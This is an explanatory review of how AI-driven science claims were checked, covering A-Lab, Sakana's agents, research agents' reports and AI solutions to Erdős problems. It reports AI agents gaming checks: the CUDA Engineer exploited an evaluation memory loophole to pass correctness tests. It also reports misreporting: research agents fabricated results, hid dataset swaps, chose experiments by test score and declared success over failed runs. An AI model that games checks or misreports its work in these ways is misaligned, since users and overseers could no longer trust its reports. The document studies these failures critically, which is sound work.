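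To identify a compound, chemists usually calculate the diffraction pattern of a candidate structure, then adjust details such as the spacing until the pattern fits the measurement as closely as possible. A-Lab had automated this method, called Rietveld refinement. A good fit shows that the candidate is compatible with the data, but other structures may fit equally well, so chemists have to try the known compounds that the same ingredients could form before they claim a new one.

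Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised concerns on X soon after publication. He then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton for a full reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The team used software to extract numbers from the published plots. The software had trouble with the green dots that marked the measurements, so the team reconstructed the measurements by adding the fitted curve to the plotted error. They acknowledged that the resulting data were poorer than the originals and that their own fits weren't definitive.

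A-Lab's developers classed 36 samples as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half the product, and another seven as partial successes. People had finished two of the 36 by hand. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of the 36 full successes.

| Error | Samples affected, of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
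| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the elements are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

One of the two hand-finished samples, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how the reanalysis worked. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites, which should produce an extra peak near 21°, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can mix in any proportion, and the width of the crystal's repeating unit shrinks almost linearly from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab sample measured 4.203, which corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the formula. So the sample was very probably an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for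 years.

X-ray diffraction sometimes can't show which compound a sample contains. Tin and antimony differ by a single electron, so X-rays barely distinguish them, and the predicted ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony has almost the same diffraction pattern as a known disordered one. Leeman and colleagues preferred the known compound, which belongs to the family of the pigment Naples yellow, because it explained the data without a new material.

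They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, and that about two thirds of its claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that the approach was still "worthy of high-level publication". Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with additional data. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

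The A-Lab group did not formally correct its paper until 2026. In the *Author Correction*, the group reported that it had reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. It had dropped one further compound that was in the training data by mistake. Reviewers checked this reanalysis. The group also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. On PubMed Central, its summary line still credits A-Lab with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

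The two sides are now closer than one would expect from their headline numbers. A-Lab's group claims that robots made 36 of 57 intended compounds, in ordered or partly disordered form. The critics mostly deny that these were new, and the corrected paper no longer says they were. The two sides still disagree about whether a disordered version counts as the compound the database predicted.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, used a stricter definition of success when they tried to make 34 predicted compounds. The compounds came from three public databases, including the Materials Project, a large database of calculated structures that had also supplied A-Lab's targets. Only four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before, while ten formed disordered versions. The team used only arc melting, so some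 of the failures might form by another method. Their first check for novelty missed earlier reports of three compounds. One of these was in the ICSD even though the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical", the label A-Lab had used to choose its targets.

### The AI Scientist

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a research agent for machine learning. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote that the agent starts from a small working program, proposes a change, searches the literature for similar ideas, runs the experiments and writes a paper, all for about $15. They claimed that some of its papers exceeded the acceptance threshold of a top machine-learning conference. They based this claim on the ratings of an automated reviewer they had built on GPT-4o.

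The team had tested the automated reviewer on 500 papers submitted to a 2022 conference whose decisions were public. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 65%. The figure for human reviewers, estimated from an experiment at another conference, was 66%. But the automated reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human false-accept rate was 17%.

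The test papers were also written by people. A machine-written paper can contain faults that are rare in human papers and can't be detected from the text. Lu and colleagues themselves reported that one of the agent's papers named the wrong model of graphics processor for its experiments, when the agent had no way of knowing which model was used.

Sakana had released the system's code, and Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. Its literature search classed established techniques as novel, including micro-batching, a common way of splitting up training data. The papers it produced listed a median of five references, and some contained invented results or placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here". This was a small evaluation by one team, and the team was still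 impressed that a system could produce a complete manuscript for so little money and with only a few hours of human work.

The 2024 claim that the first AI Scientist's papers were good enough for a top conference rests on the developers' own reviewer. In 2026, *Nature* published a paper on a later version of the system, but that doesn't verify those earlier papers. By then, researchers had tested the first system's successor, AI Scientist v2, for misreporting.

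### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana announced another agent, the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels in Nvidia's CUDA language. Kernels are small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the standard software library. It published an archive of more than 30,000 kernels and said that over 17,000 had passed its correctness test.

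The test compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's, and the agent kept the fastest kernels that passed. People on X began running the published kernels almost immediately. One reported that a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was three times slower than PyTorch. Another suggested that the kernel was reading the correct answer from memory the test had already used, so it could pass without doing the computation.

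Sakana admitted the fault within days and apologised. It said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It promised to fix the test and revise the paper.

Even a rare loophole matters when a search selects for speed. Suppose one kernel in 1,000 exploits a loophole and appears 100 times faster than PyTorch, while the best legitimate kernels are five times faster. Among 30,000 kernels, about 30 would exploit the loophole and take all of the top 30 places, so every headline example could be false even though 99.9% of the archive was legitimate.

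The original headline speed-ups are therefore no longer valid, although some of the kernels may be both correct and faster. Later in 2025, a Sakana team published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduced a stricter benchmark and again reported kernels that ran faster than PyTorch.

### The MIT preprint

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a preprint from late 2024, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents when they had an AI tool for designing materials. Output rose by 81% among the most productive tenth, according to the preprint. Its only author, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that the company had given the tool to about 1,000 scientists in stages, in random order.

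The preprint's evidence was a dataset from an unnamed company. Readers could check whether the statistics made sense but not whether the experiment had happened. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, praised the work, and major newspapers and *Nature*'s news section covered it. Other researchers cited it dozens of times within months.

Someone with experience in computational materials science then took doubts about the paper to Acemoglu, who brought them to MIT. Critics have since pointed out that few companies employ that many materials scientists across such a range of materials, and that one tool is unlikely to work for ceramics, glasses and polymers alike. They also noted that nearly every measure gave a clear, statistically significant result, which is unusual for real workplace data. These warning signs don't prove that anyone invented the data, since an unusual company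 could exist and a real experiment could produce clean results.

MIT, which had access that the critics lacked, conducted a confidential review and announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the author was no longer at the university. MIT also asked for the preprint to be withdrawn, which has since happened. It kept the findings of its review private, citing student privacy law and its own policy, so outsiders still don't know whether the experiment took place. So neither the 44% figure nor the paper's withdrawal shows whether AI speeds up materials research.

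### Who controlled the check

In all five episodes, the people who made the claim also controlled how it was checked. Google DeepMind calculated the energies of its own crystals, and A-Lab used its own software to evaluate its samples. Sakana wrote or adapted the tests for both of its agents, and the MIT student was the only researcher known to have worked with his data. Such self-checking is still common. Of the nine systems in Ding and colleagues' survey that run the whole research cycle on their own, only one had an externally validated check inside that cycle, and that system predates agents built on language models.

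Outsiders could find faults only to the extent that they had access to the underlying material. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor could run Sakana's kernels, and outsiders discredited the headline speed-ups within days. Cheetham and Seshadri could search GNoME's structures in a public database and published their critique in under five months. A-Lab's critics had to recover measurements from pictures, and the correction came more than two years after the paper. Outsiders had no data for the MIT preprint, and it took a university investigation to discredit it.

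Older research systems show that better records were possible. Ding and colleagues point to Adam, a robot scientist from 2009 that studied yeast genes. Its developers had it log each hypothesis and the origin of each result in a form that other people's software could read.

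## Research agents that misreport their own work, 2025

Agents built on language models also keep logs, though few are as orderly as Adam's. In 2025 several teams compared agents' reports with their logs and code, or redid the work themselves. Some found that agents had invented results. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the team behind MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of research agents, found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. Other teams found reports whose numbers were real but misleading, because the agent had not said how it chose its data or which runs it left out. These findings describe the systems of 2025, whose models are now out of date.

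### Choices that don't reach the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Agent Laboratory works through fixed stages, from literature review to report writing. AI Scientist v2, the successor to Sakana's first agent, explores a branching tree of experiments and develops the most promising ones.

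Luo and colleagues invented a task for the agents, because the models might remember good answers to a familiar one from their training data. Each example is a string of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For instance, a rule might accept only strings that have exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The agent has to design a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Luo and colleagues controlled the rules, the labels and the difficulty, so they could test for one failure at a time.

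They first tested how the systems choose benchmarks, the datasets researchers use to evaluate a method. They prepared 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked each system to choose four. The systems could see the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list. Removing the previous scores barely changed this. AI Scientist v2 named datasets in only 350 of its 1,000 research plans, and 47% of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the previous scores, that share fell to 18%, about what an even spread would give, so the system had favoured datasets on which high scores were already known to be possible.

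Luo and colleagues next tested for data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data reaches a program while its developer is still building it. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a program that has learned the rule perfectly will match only about 80% or 70% of these labels, so a much higher score means something has gone wrong.

Two of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs and five of AI Scientist v2's 20 used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, though neither system peeked at the test data. Three of those AI Scientist v2 runs reported 100% accuracy, and a fourth reported 97%. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the switch, and some of the AI Scientist v2 papers didn't either. According to the log of one run, the agent made its own data to speed up training or prototyping. That is reasonable while testing code, but it makes the final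 accuracy figure meaningless.

To test whether systems choose their metrics selectively, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid accuracy scores, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one score fell more than the other. A system that reported selectively would publish only the higher score.

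Each system did this task 40 times. When the instructions mentioned the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which Luo and colleagues had lowered it. When the colour score came first, it reported both scores in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape score, which was the favourable one, in the other three. Those three runs are consistent with selective reporting but too few to establish it, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. AI Scientist v2 reported both scores in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16 others, it used different measures instead of the two the instructions had asked for.

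The clearest failure was in how the systems chose among finished experiments. Both run several, then use an internal scoring step to decide which one to build on or report. Researchers normally make this choice with validation data and keep the test data for a single final measurement. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five experiments each, ranked so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that didn't use test scores would have kept choosing the same experiments.

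They ran the selection step ten times per project, or 200 times in each condition. AI Scientist v2 chose the top-ranked experiment 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It never chose the bottom-ranked experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time once that experiment had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's preference for the top experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and its choice of the bottom one rose from 1% to 10%. These shifts show that test scores strongly influence what the systems select. The 49% figure is not an estimate of how often they report the wrong experiment, because real experiments seldom have test scores that run exactly opposite to their validation scores.

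### The best of ten seeds

Selecting by test score inflates a result even if every number is genuine. Suppose an agent adds a new component to an image classifier, and the component does nothing. With or without it, the classifier's average accuracy is 80%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points between seeds. The agent trains the new version with ten seeds and gets these accuracies:

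76.9, 78.0, 78.7, 79.2, 79.8, 80.2, 80.8, 81.3, 82.0, 83.1

The new version's runs average 80%, the same as the old version's. But the agent compares the new version's best run, 83.1%, with the old version's average, so the added component appears to improve the score by 3.1 points when it has no effect.

The agent didn't need unusual luck to get this result. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected value of the highest of *n* independent scores is:

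*μ* + *c*ₙ*σ*, where *c*ₙ = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*. For the highest score to be at *x*, one of the *n* scores must be there and the other *n* − 1 must be below it. For ten seeds, *c*ₙ is about 1.54, so the expected best score is 80 + 1.54 × 2, or about 83.1%. With 100 seeds, it would be about 85%. The agent can produce a larger "improvement" just by running more seeds.

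Reporting the mean of all ten runs would remove the false gain. Training the old version with ten seeds too and comparing the best run of each version would also work, as would rerunning the new version with fresh seeds. Checking the reported number against the log wouldn't help, because the log does contain a run that scored 83.1%, and only someone who also sees the other nine runs can spot the problem.

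### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs help an automated auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of the four failures, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the failure. The auditor received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code, and classified the failure as present or absent.

| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
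| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With only the papers, the auditor caught 47% of the failures. Tossing a coin would catch 50%, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the papers. With the logs and code, it caught 78%. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for any paper by a research agent.

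The auditor would still raise many false alarms, because most real papers presumably don't have any given failure. If 100 of 1,000 papers did, then at the overall rates the auditor would catch 78 and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so only about 22% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm could help a human reviewer decide where to look, but it would be a poor reason to reject a paper.

The 80% for data leakage may also be too optimistic. Leakage hardly ever occurred naturally, so Luo and colleagues planted it by changing the code and then edited the logs to match. Those logs were certain to contain a trace of the failure, but in real use an agent might make a bad choice without logging it. The experiments also covered only two systems and one field, and Luo and colleagues warn against applying the results to others.

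### Success declared over failed experiments

Logs also don't help if the evaluator reads a summary instead of them. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as planning and evaluation, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

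Trehan and Chopra found that the agents consistently reported success despite clear failures. They traced this to how the agents evaluated experiments: they read the report files written during the run instead of the raw logs. An optimistic summary from one stage became the evidence for the next. The drafts then exaggerated further, with phrases such as "the first ever paper" and "seminal contributions".

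In one of the failed projects, the agents were supposed to combine a planning method based on tree search with a model of an unpredictable environment. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. Claude Code replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method, but the project kept its old name. The test environment was so easy that the new method and the baseline both performed almost perfectly, so the comparison could not show which was better.

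Another project needed a working copy of an established system as its baseline. The copy received zeros instead of the real rewards, so the part that learns from rewards learned nothing. The baseline performed 95% below published benchmarks, but the agents still tested their hypothesis against it.

The evaluation agent caught some of this. It wrote that the first project's name was misleading and that the experiment had failed to test the hypothesis meaningfully. It rated the second project's faithfulness to the plan as "Low". So agents can recognise a failed experiment, at least when their task is to evaluate it. Trehan and Chopra didn't count how often they did so.

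The accepted paper began as an attempt to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, by measuring how much the model's answers vary. The method failed, and an agent turned the project into a study of why it failed. Even so, the automated draft emphasised the positive and played down serious limitations. People had to point out degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results, and they edited the text to tone down its claims. The published version is therefore weak evidence of how honestly the agents would have reported their work on their own.

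Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four projects are too few to estimate how common any of these failures is. They suspect that training models to give agreeable answers makes them optimistic, but they didn't test this.

### Two gates before the report

One remedy is to keep a claim out of the report until a program has found evidence for it. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tried this on eight short computing tasks, such as training a small model or exporting a chart. EviBound relies on MLflow, a widely used program that stores the status, measurements and output files of each machine-learning run under its own ID.

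The approval gate operates before the experiment:

1. The agent writes a contract listing the run's ID, the metrics it will record, the files it will produce and the status that will count as success.
2. The gate rejects the contract if a field is missing, if a metric has no type or permitted range, if the list of files is empty, or if a value is a placeholder such as "TBD".
3. Three reviewing agents rate their confidence in the contract, and each rating must be at least about 0.7.
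4. If the contract fails, the agent can revise it, at most twice.

The verification gate operates afterwards, by querying MLflow:

1. It looks up the run by its ID.
2. It confirms that the run's status is "FINISHED".
3. It confirms that every file in the contract exists.
4. If the contract requires particular metrics, it confirms that MLflow has a value for each one and that the value is in the permitted range.

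A claim that fails any of these steps goes back for repair, again at most twice, and stays out of the report unless it passes.

Chen compared three versions of the system, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first had no gates, only instructions to reflect on and criticise its work. It claimed success on all eight tasks, but none of the claims passed verification. With only the verification gate, two of the eight failed. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. The whole set took 26 minutes with both gates, compared with 24 without gates.

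These results are less dramatic than they look. Logging to MLflow was optional for the version without gates, so it could have completed a task properly and still failed verification. Its score of zero out of eight therefore shows only that the evidence was missing. The perfect score with both gates was nearly guaranteed, because the claims had already passed a verification gate that uses essentially the same MLflow query Chen used for scoring.

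The case for the approval gate is weaker still. When verification worked alone, it caught both failures, so neither would have reached the report. In one, the agent had promised eight metrics and logged five. In the other, it had given a placeholder as the run ID. An approval gate can save time by catching such contracts early, but here it also blocked a task that had passed under verification alone. (Chen's tables disagree about whether that version verified five tasks or six.)

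Chen argues that a single run of each task is enough, because a run ID either exists or doesn't, and compares the experiment to asking whether parachutes reduce deaths among skydivers. The same query always gives the same answer, but the agent may behave differently next time and log a file that it failed to log before. One run of eight short tasks, designed and scored by one author, can't show how often agents make false claims or how often the gates block good work. The 8% overhead is also uncertain, since the version with one gate took 28 minutes, longer than the version with two.

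The experiment shows that such gates take little effort to build and can enforce a minimum standard of evidence. But the standard only requires that the evidence exist, so an agent that reports the best of ten seeds could satisfy every item on both lists. EviBound could also let an agent lower its target after seeing the result, because it sends the agent back to refine the contract when a metric falls outside its permitted range.

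### Traceable statements that are wrong

Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, links every statement in its reports to the code or published paper it came from. A user gives it a dataset and a question, and it works for up to 12 hours. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. In *Kosmos* (2025), its developers Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had scientists evaluate 102 statements from three of the agent's reports, and the scientists judged 79.4% of them to be supported. The paper gives the results for each type of statement only as percentages, but these match the whole numbers below.

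| Type of statement | Supported | Implied count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

To check a statement about data, the evaluator repeated the analysis without seeing Kosmos's code. In one case, Kosmos had reported a very strong correlation in mouse brains between carnosine, a small molecule, and a type of fat. The evaluator found that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice, and that the real correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Kosmos had cited its code for this statement, as it had for all the others, which made it possible to find the error but didn't prevent it.

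Evaluators looked for support for statements about the literature in published papers, and could accept a statement even if parts of it remained inconclusive. The test for synthesis statements, which interpret the findings, was easier in one respect, because evaluators had to assume that the underlying results were correct and judge only whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference from them. A sound inference from a faulty analysis would pass. Kosmos still did worst in this category. Mitchener and colleagues think it tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value, and they report that evaluators noticed its "excessively strong claims".

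The developers' procedure may have raised the scores. Evaluators could initially answer "unsure", but if a statement was unclear or incomplete, the developers clarified it or supplied more information and then asked for a definite verdict. Ordinary readers of a Kosmos report don't get that help. The developers also chose the three reports, which they call representative. There were only 19 synthesis statements, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 77% if the statements are treated as independent.

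Reporting 79.4% accuracy with a breakdown is far more informative than saying the system is accurate, and it lets readers estimate how many errors to expect. According to Mitchener and colleagues, an average report contains three or four discoveries with 25 claims each. If 20.6% of the claims are wrong, each report contains about 15 to 21 wrong claims. The report doesn't mark which claims are wrong, and the developers say that no automated method can reliably find them.

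### Tests of newer agents

Some 2026 models, such as GPT-6 Astra, make fewer false reports than their predecessors in their developers' own tests, but overclaiming is still common in outside tests. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes review tasks that required agents to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Even at the lowest rate, about 40% of all runs misled the user. Runs that overclaimed were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent opened every file.

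These figures don't show a trend since 2025, because the tasks differ too much. The type of misreporting may be changing, though the evidence is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* cites two case studies from 2026 in which agents reported selectively rather than inventing results. It also cites *Into the Unknown* (2026), which reports 114 integrity failures, most of them claims of work the agents never did or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

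Misreporting in everyday coding is usually less serious. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents that identified seven recurring kinds of mismatch between developers and agents, including one in how agents report progress. Most episodes took extra effort from developers and reduced their trust, but did no damage. In research, misreporting may do more harm because other people may build on a false result before anyone notices.

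*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) traces misreporting to the gap between what an agent did and the broader outcome it claimed. In one case, an agent tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real client program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would now start normally, but it still hung on the next attempt. The paper suggests that the agent instead report the test itself and say that it used a stand-in, so that the user knows the real startup remains untested.

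## AI mathematics from the Erdős announcement to First Proof, October 2025 to mid-2026

To check a research agent's report, outsiders first have to work out what the agent ran. Mathematical claims are easier to check because the statement is precise, the proof needs no data or equipment, and all the evidence can appear on the page. That made mathematics the clearest place to measure the claim gap, since anyone can compare the number of problems a project says it has solved with the number still counted as solved after other people have read the solutions.

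The hard part of AI-assisted research mathematics is getting people to read the proofs. In July 2025, an OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind's score was officially certified, while former medallists graded OpenAI's, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Contest problems have known solutions and many people can mark the answers, but a long research proof may have only a handful of qualified readers. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said that no human has read, or is going to read, the 100- to 200-page papers that people now generate and check with AI.

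### Ten "open" problems

Bloom started erdosproblems.com in 2023 because Paul Erdős had scattered his questions over more than 1,000 papers and it was hard to track which ones had been solved. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as "open". According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site one evening that month. He and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to look for published solutions to the listed problems.

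Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). He also claimed progress on eleven more and said the problems had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, which sounded as if GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs.

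Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Futurism's *Do the Math*. His site listed a problem as "open" if he personally didn't know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found such papers. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of the posts within days and admitted the mistake, but The Decoder reports that at least one of them knew what GPT-5 had contributed when he wrote "found solutions". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

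OpenAI described the work accurately a month later. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the model helped locate published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others. The ten solutions were therefore literature finds, not new proofs. The phrase "found solutions" could describe either, but "previously unsolved" wrongly implied new proofs. The finds were still useful, because mathematicians had been wasting time on problems already solved.

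### Checking that a solution is new

In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They noticed that the model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had independently resolved an Erdős problem that humans hadn't.

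A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto accepted the correction, said he had now made the same mistake twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

By 4 January 2026, the pair had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the company Harmonic, to produce a Lean proof, which verified the solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes two further checks. Forum members established that the AI had worked autonomously, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, vouched for this. Another participant, KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that people claimed AI had solved, searched for one here and found nothing. The write-up therefore claims only that nobody had found earlier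 literature by the date of writing. Barreto's Christmas post had a similar qualification, but this time someone outside the project had done the search.

### What survived from 700 problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a much larger search, giving the 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave unusually full counts of the outcomes in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, and say they emphasised these counts on Tao's advice.

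| Stage | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Seemingly new solutions, full or partial | 4 |

The people who first sorted the 212 answers were mostly not specialists in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly, which risked some misjudgments. They passed 27 candidates to a smaller group of experts. At least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers therefore never reached the shortlist, presumably because they solved an unintended version of the problem.

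The first cut also shows how reliably a model can filter errors from its own work. The verifier accepted 137 fundamentally flawed answers. Feng and colleagues didn't have enough people to grade the outputs for the other 488 problems. If all 488 were wrong, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, a false-accept rate of 22%. Any correct answers among the 488 would make the rate higher.

Fifty answers were technically correct but mathematically meaningless. Often the agent had picked the wrong definition from several valid ones, because nobody had specified which conventions Bloom's site uses. In other cases the site had miscopied the problem, or Erdős had stated it badly. For example, Aletheia solved a fairly hard version of Problem 75 that the site had copied faithfully from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then realised that Erdős's own wording was flawed, so in this case the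 statement match problem began in the original source.

Finding out whether a solution was new took longer than checking the mathematics. Problem 397 illustrates the difference. Write C(*m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of such numbers to be equal if no *m* appears twice. Aletheia answered no, with a formula that gives a new pair of equal products for every whole number from 3 upwards. The first pair is:

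C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49)

A reader can check this on a calculator, since C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), and both 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 equal 5,544. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later produced the same answer independently. Someone then discovered that the problem was essentially a question from the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team, which a commenter on a contest forum had called "too easy".

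Searches like this kept lowering the count of new solutions. Feng and colleagues had once counted nine, but were down to five when they published at the end of January. Within a week, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that the solution to part of Problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted in November on another problem's page. The team searched Aletheia's logs and found that it had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. They reclassified the solution as an independent rediscovery, which left four.

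Of the 13 meaningful answers, two were apparently new solutions to whole problems, two were new solutions to parts of problems, four were rediscoveries, and five identified published solutions. One of the new solutions, to Problem 652, followed immediately from existing results. The most interesting, to Problem 1051, led to a research paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalised it. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the solutions was worth a paper by itself and called their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

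Each row of the table could support a different headline: 32% of Aletheia's gradable candidates were right, it answered 13 of 700 open problems, or it found something new on four. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, explains why 13 of 700 should not be read as a success rate. The 13 combines new solutions with old ones that the agent looked up, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were unsolved. The survey also repeats the original split of five new solutions and eight old ones, although it covers events up to October 2026, eight months after the correction.

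In May 2026, another Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The total was smaller than the earlier 700 because the team used only problems already written in formal logic. This avoids much of the trouble with ambiguous wording, but it also means that comparing 9 of 353 with the earlier 4 of 700 doesn't show how much the agents improved, because the two sets of problems are different.

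### A public list of AI contributions

Tao set up a wiki page, which other members of the community helped to maintain, to keep track of all these claims. It sorts AI contributions by how much people were involved and by what was already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* gives the counts from the page's last update, on 30 June 2026. The main categories were:

| Category | Problems |
| --- | --- |
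| AI alone, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI alone, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI alone, building on work already known | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |
| AI search for earlier literature | 77 |
| Formalisation | 184 |

"Alone" means that the page's contributors considered the human involvement insignificant. The first row lists solutions for which nobody has found a precedent yet, so an entry can move to the second row when someone finds an old paper. By the end of June, the first two rows held 81 problems, assuming none appears in both, and people had found earlier work for 24 of them, or about 30%.

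The page is a better record than a list of announcements, because a claim that turns out not to be new stays visible under a different heading. But it can't show how often AI succeeds, because nobody recorded how many problems people had tried without success, contributors chose what to include, and a listed result may be partial, unverified or wrong. One problem can also appear in several categories, so adding up the rows would overstate the number of problems.

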